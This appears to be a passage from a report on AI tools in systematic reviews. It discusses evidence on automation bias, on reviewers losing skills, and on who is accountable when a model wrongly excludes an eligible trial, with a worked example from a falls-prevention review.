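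Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took a harsh AI mark as a sign of a competent marker. Teachers answered the questions about competence only after choosing their own marks, so they may have answered partly to justify those marks. The effect of the AI label appeared largest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers.

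*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
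|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced readers gave the right rating in about one case in five, close to the value of c in the example. If a team corrected its model's mistakes at the very experienced readers' rate, and the model missed 5% of eligible studies, the team would still miss about 2.7%. The table may understate how often radiologists noticed that the suggestion was wrong, because they could reject it and then choose another wrong category. As in the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the AI was simulated.

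### Reviewers using real software

Research on this question in systematic reviewing began before LLMs. Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues recruited 41 volunteers for *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials* (2019). Two-thirds of them had completed at least five reviews. Each volunteer assessed the risk of bias in four trials. For two of the trials, chosen at random, a machine-learning program called RobotReviewer had filled in judgements and highlighted the sentences that supported them. The volunteers could change both the judgements and the highlighting.

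In a study by Soboczenski and colleagues, volunteers worked about 25% faster with RobotReviewer's suggestions, after adjustment for differences between individuals (95% confidence interval 8% to 38%). They left 301 of the 328 suggested judgements (91%) unchanged. The study compared the suggestions only with the volunteers' final versions, so the high acceptance rate could reflect accurate suggestions or uncritical volunteers. If RobotReviewer was right 91% of the time, the volunteers may have corrected every error. If it was right 80% of the time, at least 11% of the final judgements were wrong.

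Soboczenski and colleagues, who developed RobotReviewer, argue that the volunteers did not simply accept its output. Assessing a trial with the tool still took more than 12 minutes on average, and the volunteers edited over a third of the highlighted passages. This is reasonable evidence that they read the passages, but weaker evidence that they questioned the tool's judgements, since a reviewer can edit the highlighting and still accept the conclusion attached to it. One volunteer worried that reviewers would look only at the suggested text instead of the full article. A reviewer who did so could edit the highlights carefully but miss a problem mentioned elsewhere in the article.

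Some newer systems require a person's approval before they continue. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) developed and tested one, CoSLR, in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*. It uses LLM agents to draft a review's plan, searches and report. The researcher must approve the search strategy, select the papers and validate the final report. Islam and colleagues note that a researcher could pass any of these checkpoints with a single confirmation, even without checking anything.

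In a study of CoSLR, 63 people, mostly students and researchers with a background in software engineering, tried the tool for about 15 minutes and then completed a questionnaire. They rated how far they trusted its summaries and reports "without additional human checking" on a scale from 1 to 5. Of the 63, 22 (34.9%) chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2. High trust was more common among those who did not call themselves researchers (43.5%) than among those who did (30.0%), but with so few people this difference could easily be chance.

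Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of the participants would let unchecked text stand. However, the survey measured stated trust, and nobody observed whether participants checked anything. Trust may not predict checking, because a journal's requirements or a near deadline could also affect whether someone checks a summary. Everyone used the version with checkpoints, so the survey can't show whether checkpoints make people more careful. In the first test of PARIS, described earlier, the researcher handed a checkpoint's decisions back to the software.

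### When assistance helps

Even a person who defers too much to a good model may do better than a person with no model. In the example at the start, the team misses 4% of eligible studies if the reader overturns only one in five of the model's wrong exclusions, and 13% if the reader works alone. Automation bias does the most harm when the team could have had an independent check for the same reading time.

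Using a poor model can increase the share of relevant records a team misses. Llama 4 Scout found 80% of relevant records in the emergency department review described earlier. If a reader overturned one in five of such a model's wrong exclusions, the team would miss 16% of relevant records, more than a reader without any tool would miss.

Two small tests found that people worked faster and better with a model's help. In *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining*, two medical researchers each completed 360 data extraction tasks, half of them with answers from a model called LEADS. Their accuracy was 85% with the model and 80% without it, and the average time per task fell from 114 seconds to 83. They said the model's answers needed checking but helped them find the relevant part of an article quickly. This kind of help may lead to less automation bias, because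 the reader goes to the source and can see whether the answer is there.

The gain in screening was larger in *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models*, which tested TrialMind. Two people picked the 10 records most likely to be relevant from each set of 100. When TrialMind had ranked the records first, their recall was 71.4% higher and they took 44.2% less time. The improvement in recall is relative, so a rise from 35% to 60% would count as about 71%. Someone who took the top 10 would have done as well as the ranking, so the test measures the quality of the ranking more than people's ability to correct it.

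A model can also check decisions people have already made. Mäntylä and colleagues used models as a second opinion on human screening decisions and found human errors that could have made the reviews miss relevant evidence. They think this may be especially useful for novices and small teams. The original screeners had not seen the models' answers, so the models could not have influenced their decisions. The person who settles the disagreements sees both answers, but only has to examine the disputed records and has a reason to look closely at each.

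### Trained reviewers over weeks of work

People leaned towards AI suggestions in experiments with students, radiologists and teachers, so trained reviewers probably do too. The size of the effect is much less likely to be the same, because reviewing differs from the experiments in ways that could make people better or worse at catching errors.

The biggest difference between these experiments and the 10,000-record review is that errors are much rarer in the review. In the mammography experiment, 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, and in the emissions experiment, 4 of the last 7. In the review, the software excludes 8,915 records, of which 5 are eligible. A person who reads the exclusions will come across a wrong one about once in every 1,800 records, or after 30 hours of reading at a minute each. By then, the person has seen the model make well over a thousand correct decisions. Beck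 and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on an algorithm after it had performed well. Their own experiment found no such effect, but it gave people only three suggestions to judge the algorithm by.

Trained reviewers should catch more errors of interpretation than online workers do, because they know the subject and may have written the criteria, whereas the online workers learned the rules from a few instruction screens. The mammography results suggest that experience reduces the bias considerably but does not remove it. However, students often screen the titles and abstracts, and they may resemble the graduate students in the Utrecht experiment more than a review's lead author.

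The experiments were also short. The teachers marked one exercise, the CoSLR participants had about 15 minutes, and Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may be too few to reveal the effects of fatigue. Their participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest. They may have sped up because they were learning the task or because their attention was fading. Beck and colleagues also cite evidence that people rely more on an initial suggestion when time is short, so reviewers with a deadline may miss more of a model's mistakes.

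Other features of real reviews could make people more careful. Reviewers put their names to the result, which may motivate them more than a chance of winning £0.75. They can discuss doubtful records with colleagues, and over several weeks they may come across some of the model's errors. Earlier research cited by Beck and colleagues found that people who see an algorithm make a mistake become less willing to use it, even when it outperforms people. A team that finds one wrongly excluded record might check the rest more closely, or it might overturn correct decisions.

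Researchers have rarely tested under working conditions whether people catch a model's mistakes. *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews* (Jardim, Rose and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised study of RobotReviewer within two projects at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. The study covered 26 trials and six reviewers, too few to measure how often people miss an uncommon error. Cochrane's CESAR study should provide better evidence, because it will compare the accuracy of semi-automated and fully automated versions of each task, giving an estimate of how much a person's check improves accuracy.

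## How automation may erode reviewers' skills

Checking a model's decisions requires much the same skills as making those decisions oneself. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways in which AI could leave people without those skills. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. Upskilling inhibition is failing to acquire a skill because a tool does the work that would have taught it. Automation could also leave reviewers knowing less about the studies they summarise, even if they keep all their skills.

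### What reviewers could lose

The skill that experienced reviewers would be most likely to lose through automation is applying criteria to unclear records. Someone who has screened for years remembers how earlier teams handled an abstract that gives participants' average age but not the minimum. If a model decides most records, the reviewer sees fewer of these cases and forgets how teams settled earlier ones. The reviewer then becomes slower or less consistent, and no longer notices when the model wrongly excludes a record.

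The main skill novices may fail to learn is how to spot flawed trials. A student who extracts data from 30 falls trials by hand will find one in which many people left the exercise group, and another whose main outcome changed between the methods and the results. After finding a few such problems, the student starts to look for them. A student who receives completed risk-of-bias forms can read about these problems without having to find any, and may not notice when a form misses one. Universities count on students learning this skill by doing reviews. *The Systematic Review as a Doctor of Nursing Practice (DNP) Project* lists what nursing students should gain from doing a review, including the ability to judge the quality of studies and to see gaps and inconsistencies in a literature.

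Even in a single review, automation can keep reviewers from gaining knowledge of the field. Someone who has read 100 trials about falls can see that a pooled estimate looks odd or that a well-known trial is missing. A reviewer who starts from a finished table will find these problems much harder to spot.

Some researchers already use AI while they are getting to know a subject. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes ten researchers who tried AI on 19 evidence products for the UK foreign ministry, most of them reviews done in six days. The researchers mentioned using a chat tool to clarify the scope of a question nine times and for preliminary research eight times, but to assess the quality of sources only four times. A chat tool may well help someone learn a field faster, but the pilot polled the researchers' attitudes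 and did not test what they knew about their topics afterwards.

### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known argument that automation undermines the people who supervise it comes from Bainbridge's (1983) *Ironies of Automation*, which considers industrial plant operators who watch an automatic process and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong. But skills fade and knowledge becomes harder to recall when people don't use them. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since only watched it may therefore be inexperienced again. Bainbridge also argued that this kind of knowledge develops only when people use it and see the results, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Automated plants at the time seemed to be relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation of operators would not have.

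Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators are also asked to judge whether the system is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to reviewing, because Bainbridge was mostly concerned with people working under time pressure. She thought that people without it could be impressive problem solvers. A reviewer who doubts an exclusion has time to open the article, reread the criteria and ask a colleague the next day.

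The point about rare faults does apply, because wrong exclusions are so rare in the falls review that a person looking for them is much like an operator watching a steady dial. Bainbridge also observed that automation makes the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. Manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A reviewer who sees only the borderline records that a tool passes on has no such feel for the ordinary ones.

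The argument is strongest for a team that uses a tool on review after review and still relies on people to catch its errors. It would weaken if tools became so accurate that nobody needed to check them. However, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three other fields that depend on technology and found that Bainbridge's problems remained even though systems had become faster and more reliable.

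### Direct evidence about reviewers

There is almost no evidence on whether automation erodes reviewers' skills. No published study appears to have tested how well reviewers screen or appraise studies unaided before and after they adopt AI. The UK Health Security Agency has planned focus groups and interviews with its review staff about their roles and skills, but these would record staff perceptions rather than measure ability.

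The same limit applies to the largest collection of views so far. O’Keefe, Eastaugh and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns of AI use in evidence synthesis based practices*, gathered 248 concerns from 80 respondents at three events and in one survey. Knowledge and skills was the largest theme, with 60 concerns (24%), but most of these were about people not knowing enough about AI. Only three mentioned losing skills. Some people may have given the same answer twice, and the count doesn't show how strongly anyone felt. People who have only recently started using these tools have also had little time to lose skills.

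Teachers of review methods have begun to report problems in reviews that students produce with AI tools. *When AI Meets Systematic Reviews* (Salehi-Pourmehr, Kabiri and Hajebrahimi, 2026) describes a PhD student who used an AI tool for most of a review of 59 studies and finished in about two days. The manuscript looked professional, but the supervisor found that the search didn't match the review question, and an experienced librarian had to redo it. The extraction tables looked complete but lacked information that appeared only in the full articles. The student had also rated the certainty of the evidence without doing the groundwork, and could not clearly justify the ratings.

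This fits upskilling inhibition, but a student's first review might have had a weak search even if done by hand. The case also resembles Bainbridge's plants in that an experienced supervisor found the faults, and it is unclear who would find them if the next supervisors had all trained as this student did.

The debate about deskilling has gone on longer in medicine, but there is not much more evidence there. In the systematic part of their review, Natali and colleagues included 22 articles, mostly interview studies of people's opinions, conceptual papers and other reviews. They describe most accounts of deskilling as speculative or scattered across disciplines.

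### The Polish colonoscopy study

The closest evidence that experienced people lose a skill comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. The study followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had each performed over 2,000 colonoscopies. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced software that helps doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without it.

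| Period | AI assistance | Colonoscopies | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth. But nobody randomly assigned doctors to regular AI exposure, so something else may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may find less. Osmani also doubts that a clinician with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead.

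The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If they had merely come to depend on the software, they should have done at least as well with it as they had before. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a heavier workload or different patients would have lowered the later detection rates both with and without AI.

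According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Budzyń and colleagues think regular use of AI may make doctors less motivated and focused when they work without it. That would be a loss of effort more than ability, and presumably easier to reverse.

Colonoscopy is also a poor match for screening in some ways, since the doctor has to see the adenoma as it goes past, while a screener can reread an abstract. But the Polish doctors still performed every examination themselves. A team that lets a tool exclude records on its own gets no practice on those records, so its skills could fade further.

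Scientific American also describes a 2018 study of accountants, whose work is closer to reviewing because they do it at a desk and can check it. The accountants had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. Once they no longer had it, they could not remember how to do several routine tasks.

### Trials of learning with AI

Randomised trials provide more evidence about novices, because researchers can teach people something new and test them soon afterwards. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports one such trial, from a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers gave 52 software engineers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with a code library that none of them had used. Half had a chat assistant that could produce the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

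The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The engineers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions for it.

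The engineers' scores seemed to depend heavily on how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the engineers into six patterns of use. Average scores were below 40% in the three patterns where engineers left most of the coding or debugging to the assistant. They were 65% or higher in the three where engineers asked for explanations, about the same as without AI. Each set of three patterns included only 12 engineers, and they chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been better learners anyway.

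The quiz came right after the task and covered a single library, so the trial doesn't show what happens over years. More than half of the engineers had at least seven years' experience, so they were more like experienced reviewers starting on an unfamiliar subject than like students. The weakness in finding errors is still the most worrying result for review teams, because automation leaves that job to people.

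Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems either alone or with a chat assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for the others.

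That comparison was partly unfair. Liu and colleagues left out people who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants could pass this test by copying the assistant's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. The second experiment fixed this with a short test before anyone had help, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) could be chance. Afterwards, people with access to the assistant said how they had used it:

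| Group in the second experiment | People | Later problems solved | Later problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| Assistant, mainly for direct answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| Assistant, mainly for hints or explanations | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Assistant available but not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |

The groups had done about equally well on the first test. But people who ignored the assistant did better than those who never had one. This suggests that the most motivated participants chose to work alone and that the differences in the table partly reflect motivation. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern as the first two.

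Adults don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes, so the drop more likely came from missed practice, or from reluctance to make an effort again after being given the answers. Reviewers also have more reason to try, because their names go on the result, whereas these participants earned nothing extra for correct answers. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about lost skill, but they suggest that a reviewer who has just accepted 300 suggestions may be slow to open a difficult article.

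Longer studies are rare. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the large datasets on AI use contain millions of observations but no measure of learning, while the experiments that measure learning have at most about a thousand participants. One exception is *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which tracked 10,419 people on a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. People whose practice records looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except those linked to the teams for two elite contests. The study had no direct measure of who used AI, but its result fits the idea that highly skilled people can use a tool without losing much skill.

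### Whether screening teaches much

Many reviewers would be glad to do less screening, which The New Republic calls the most time-consuming part of a review. *Exploring the Role of Artificial Intelligence in Evidence Synthesis* (Eastaugh, Still and colleagues, 2025) reports that information specialists at a 2025 forum asked to do less of it. Someone who doubts that automation would erode skills could reasonably argue that a screener learns the criteria in the first few hundred records and that the rest is drudgery.

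Nobody seems to have measured how fast screeners learn, but the reply is plausible. In the review of bird perches described earlier, reviewers disagreed much less after the first 33 full texts. A screener probably learns little from the thousandth record about falls on hospital wards.

In the falls review, a random sample of 500 records would contain only about five eligible ones, so a beginner who trained on it would mostly learn what to exclude. A trainer can solve this by adding more eligible records to the sample.

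The reply is less convincing for later steps. Reviewers learn to spot flaws, and get to know a field, mainly by reading the included studies closely enough to extract their data and judge their bias. A team that uses software only for screening still has nearly all of the eligible trials to learn from, but it may never open them if software also extracts the data and assesses bias.

### Whether new skills replace the old ones

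Covidence, which sells review software, expects researchers to move from conducting reviews to designing, governing and validating automated ones. It also argues that experienced reviewers often differ from novices more in their judgement about how to apply the rules than in their knowledge of them. Both claims may be right, but novices would then need a way to acquire that judgement. The PhD student with the two-day review was already supervising an automated process but lacked the knowledge to do it well. The new skills are also in short supply, given how many of the concerns that O'Keefe and colleagues collected were about not understanding AI.

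Automation has gone further in software engineering than in evidence synthesis. In Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, some of the company's staff say that AI lets them work in areas they used to avoid, while others fear losing the deeper skills they need to write and criticise code.

Validating a model can help maintain reviewers' skills if they screen records themselves, but only looking at an accuracy score on a dashboard gives them no practice. A reviewer who screens 500 records before seeing the model's answers, then looks into every disagreement, gets practice with feedback, which Bainbridge thought essential. Ordinary screening often provides less feedback.

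### Skills that people can afford to lose

Reviewers have given up skills before. Su Golder, a speaker at the 2025 forum, recalled that information specialists once searched paper records by hand, and few people would want to go back. It seems safe to lose a skill once nobody needs it to do the work or to check it.

Translating a search from one database's format to another's may be such a skill. It takes 5.4 hours on average and sometimes as many as 75, according to a survey that Eastaugh and colleagues cite. If software did it, a librarian could test the new search by checking whether it finds trials the team already knows are eligible. This test would miss some mistakes, but it doesn't require anyone to write the search by hand.

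Reviewers who cannot judge a trial's risk of bias themselves cannot tell when a model has overlooked a flaw. A team that lost this skill would be unable to tell whether its tool worked well.

It also matters how quickly people could recover a skill if they lost access to the tool, as the accountants did. A team could probably relearn title and abstract screening in days. Learning to appraise trials takes much longer, and the team would need a teacher.

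### Jobs for assistants, students and information specialists

Automation reduces both paid work and practice, and junior researchers are likely to lose them first. Using a tool as the second screener in the falls review would remove about 167 hours of work that would often have gone to a student or research assistant. The student would also miss the discussions after screeners disagree, in which a senior colleague explains why a trial belongs in the review.

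*The evolution and adaptation of evidence synthesis during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a Canadian interview study, found that some producers of reviews had already used software in place of a second screener. One hoped that automation would leave more time to use the team's expertise on synthesis, which is a reasonable hope for people who already have that expertise.

There is little evidence about employment. Only five of the 248 concerns in O'Keefe and colleagues' study were about job losses or job security. Eastaugh and colleagues report anecdotally that information specialists hesitate over AI because of its accuracy and transparency, not because they fear for their jobs, and Golder thought there was little chance of AI replacing them. The poor recall of AI search tools supports that view for now. A 2025 UK Health Security Agency advertisement for a reviewer still listed screening, data extraction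 and appraisal, and added the development of new tools, including AI. But one advertisement and some conference remarks can't show whether institutions are hiring fewer assistants. Cheaper reviews could lead funders to order more of them, which would create work for people who check the output.

### Practising without tools

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the colonoscopy study, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Bainbridge suggested having operators take manual control for a short period in each shift or, if that was not possible, practice on a simulator.

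Both would take fairly little effort in reviewing. An experienced reviewer could screen 500 records without automation in each review, which takes about eight hours at a minute per record. For students, a finished review can serve as the simulator, because the trainer knows which studies the team included and why. The trainer can also add rare cases, such as an eligible trial with a misleading abstract. Bainbridge warned that no simulator can prepare people for unforeseen faults, so training should teach general strategies. For example, a student might learn to check the reference lists of included trials for others that were wrongly excluded.

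People may break the rules, though. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's trial, 35% of the engineers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin eventually relied on screen recordings, which few supervisors would want to impose on a colleague. A short supervised test would be less intrusive.

Students could also use AI and still do the thinking themselves, by deciding on a record first and then asking the model to explain any difference between its decision and theirs. Liu and colleagues cite a trial in which using GPT-4 lowered high-school students' later performance in mathematics, though a version designed to guide them partly prevented the harm. Nobody seems to have tried this with trainee reviewers. A trial would be simple to run. Students would screen and appraise studies from the same finished review,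 with or without AI, and a month later they would all work on a different review unaided.

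## Who is accountable when a model excludes a study

Suppose a language model screens the 10,000 titles and abstracts in the falls review. The protocol and the prompt both cover older people living in their own homes, rented or owned. The largest trial on the question recruited tenants of sheltered housing, who rent their own flats and can call a warden in an emergency. The model excludes the trial and logs the reason "participants live in a care facility". The team's methodologist had tested the prompt on 500 records, but none of them mentioned sheltered housing. A student later checks a random 500 of the 8,915 excluded records and finds no mistakes.

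The remaining trials, when pooled, show 18% fewer falls among people who attend classes (95% confidence interval 30% fewer to 4% fewer). The missing trial found 2% more falls (12% fewer to 18% more). If the team had included it, weighting each result by its precision, the estimate would have been 8% fewer falls (17% fewer to 3% more). The team concludes that classes prevent falls, when it should have concluded that classes may make little difference. A guideline panel relies on the review and recommends the classes, and health services pay for them. A year later, the missing trial's lead investigator writes to ask why the review left it out.

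No person looked at this trial and decided to exclude it. But several people and organisations made choices that allowed the mistake to happen or to go unnoticed:

| Who | What they chose | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead author | To use the tool, and how much checking was enough | That such tools miss some eligible studies | Shown the list of included trials to an outside expert |
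| Methodologist | The prompt and the test records | That no test record mentioned sheltered housing | Added unusual kinds of housing to the test |
| Student | Whether each of 500 exclusions was right | Nothing about this trial, unless the sample contained it | Very little |
| Developer | The model, its settings and what to publish about it | Whether other teams had reported the same confusion | Fixed the fault or warned users |
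| Journal | To publish the review | That a large trial was missing | Asked for the log of exclusions |
| Guideline panel | To rely on the review | That a large trial was missing | Compared the review with trials its members knew |

The student had only about a one in 18 chance of finding the trial in the sample.

Someone who is accountable for a decision must explain it to others and put right its effects. A person can be accountable without being to blame, as a shop owner is for an assistant's honest mistake.

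### The joint statement

The four main organisations that set standards for evidence synthesis hold a review's authors accountable. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence published a joint position in November 2025. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes authors answerable for deciding to use AI, for how they use it and for its effect on the review. The falls review's lead author therefore has to answer for the lost trial despite never having seen the record.

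Authors must also justify their use of a tool by showing that it is methodologically sound, suits their particular review and will not undermine its conclusions. They must report any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, but generally not AI that only corrects spelling or grammar. The report should give the tool's version and the dates of use, the evidence for relying on it, its limitations, and any interest the authors have in it.

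The falls team could have done all of this and still missed the trial. Flemyng and colleagues do not treat every error as a breach. They ask authors to consider who will use the review and how much risk of error those readers can accept. By that standard, the lead author's most likely fault was thinking that a sample of 500 was enough for a review that might inform a guideline.

Flemyng and colleagues also require human oversight, but they do not say how many exclusions a person must read. They call weighing trade-offs before a team adopts a tool "the foundation for ensuring human oversight". Oversight in this sense begins well before the model screens anything. Khalil (2026), who has long experience of leading reviews, similarly argues in *Where human judgement matters* that automation moves responsibility for the question and criteria "upstream, to design, where it is easier to overlook".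 In the falls review, the best chance to keep the trial came when the methodologist picked the test records, perhaps weeks before the model excluded it.

Khalil wants authors to state which steps they automated, which relied on human judgment, and who made those judgments. The last item goes beyond the joint statement's reporting list, which includes the steps taken to verify a tool's output but not who took them. If the falls team had followed Khalil's advice, the trial's investigator would at least know whom to ask.

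Authors who avoid AI are accountable for that choice too. In rapid reviews, one person often screens the abstracts, and Flemyng and colleagues suggest that adding AI as a second reviewer could reduce the number of missed studies.

### What developers owe

Flemyng and colleagues call on developers to follow RAISE, and in particular to publish

- how the tool works, and its terms and conditions,
- full reports of how they trained, tested and validated it, including which subjects the data covered,
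- its strengths, limitations and possible biases.

This information could have helped in the falls review. If the developer's evaluations covered only drug trials in hospital patients, the methodologist would have known that nobody had tested how the model handles housing, and could have done so.

But the four organisations can only ask companies to comply, because they control what authors publish with them and not what companies sell. They influence companies indirectly, since authors will struggle to justify using a tool if its developer has published little about it, and Cochrane considered alignment with RAISE when it chose tools for the CESAR study. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to say that they comply. A month after the joint statement, Nested Knowledge's *Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) described the company's platform as positioned to "set the benchmark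 for responsible AI in systematic reviews". Cochrane's RAISE scores give the claim some support. Still, a company's account of its own product is weaker evidence than an outside test, and Flemyng and colleagues advise authors to consider independent evaluations where they exist.

The three requests barely address what a developer should do after someone finds an error. If a model mistakes sheltered housing for a care home, it may have dropped the same trial from several reviews of falls, loneliness or home care, whereas a student who makes that mistake damages only one review. Only the developer may know which teams used that version of the model. The request for public information on limitations would cover adding the fault to a list, but it does not clearly cover writing to the affected teams, which would do more good.

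### Health agencies and journals

Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, issued a position statement on AI in 2024. NICE wants AI to support people's work on evidence, not replace it, and expects them to be open about how they used it. Canada's Drug Agency drew on NICE's position for its own, which encourages AI only where it is appropriate and adds value. Both agencies agree with the joint statement on transparency, rigour and human supervision. The main difference is their audience, since much of the evidence these agencies assess comes from companies that want them to recommend a product. A company might gain if a trial that found no benefit were left out, so the agencies have an even stronger reason than a journal to ask for the log of exclusions.

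Journals assign accountability mainly through their rules on authorship. Longwoods' *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, a publisher's policy adapted from the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, gives the usual reasoning. Software cannot be an author because it cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work, as authors must be, so the responsibility stays with people.

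In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that in August the JAMA Network, a group of American medical journals, clarified which uses authors must disclose and explained why it prohibits some others. The network still holds authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit. Elsevier updated its policies the same month, according to Zhang's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026). PLOS put its rules for authors, editors and peer reviewers in one place, and on 2 December Routledge's *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) set out the changes for that journal's contributors.

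American standards for systematic reviews may change too. A committee is revising the Institute of Medicine's 2011 standards. According to the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care*, the committee's task includes "appropriate use and human oversight of AI". David Moher, a specialist in research reporting, asked the committee in February 2026 to set standards for AI in reviews. Two representatives of RAISE presented its updated guidance in April, according to the agendas of the National Academies' webinar series *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). The committee then heard from Gartlehner about CESAR, and from the developers of the two tools in that study. The committee does not appear to have published its new standards yet.

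### Who has to correct the review

Once the investigator's letter arrives, the authors have to add the trial, rerun the analysis and tell the journal. The editors have to publish a correction, and the guideline panel has to reconsider its recommendation. The panel may not hear of the correction unless somebody tells it, and the authors are best placed to do that if they know the guideline cites their review.

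In November 2026, a National Academies committee called for faster, more transparent and more consistent corrections. Its guidance, summarised in the National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions*, is for researchers, editors, publishers, funders and research institutions. The report came out five days late because of mistakes in its references. The National Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026) explains that some citations gave the wrong first names for authors. Staff had added references during revisions after peer review, and nobody had run a final check. The institution rechecked every citation, corrected the errors, apologised and promised better procedures and training. It did not blame a named employee or say how the wrong names had got in.

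The falls team could likewise take responsibility and correct the review before anyone knows whether the prompt, the model or the sample contributed most to the error. The team still needs to find out, so that it knows what to change before using the tool again.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers, including Matthias (2004) in *The responsibility gap*, doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. Matthias argued that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can use them to choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer knows how it will behave and the operator can follow the manual, so one or the other can be held responsible for an accident. A learning machine forms its own rules from data, and neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully predict what it will do, so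 Matthias concluded that holding either of them responsible would be unjust. In Matthias's view, society must either give up such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

The argument fits the lost trial fairly well. No programmer wrote a rule that sheltered housing is a care facility, and the lead author could not have predicted that the model would treat it as one.

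However, the lead author could know that the tool would exclude some eligible studies without predicting this one, because even a tool with 95% sensitivity misses some. People are often responsible for risks they take knowingly, even when they can't say who will be harmed. A water company that skips a tenth of its safety tests, for example, is accountable for the illness that follows. So the gap covers the particular exclusion but not the decision to accept the error rate. If the lead author did not know the error rate, they had reason to find out.

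A team might also take every reasonable precaution and still miss the trial, in which case perhaps nobody is to blame. Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, takes a similar view in AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026). Shi points out that people already tolerate some error in reviews done entirely by hand, and suggests judging a review by the credibility and transparency of its process as well as its results. Transparency alone is not enough, because a team could openly report that it tested its prompt on only five records. But Shi is right that a missed trial does not by itself prove negligence. The authors would still have to correct the review.

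### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible, whereas Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure and protect the technology, even if that person had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many accounts blamed the operators, although a light in the control room had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve was closed.

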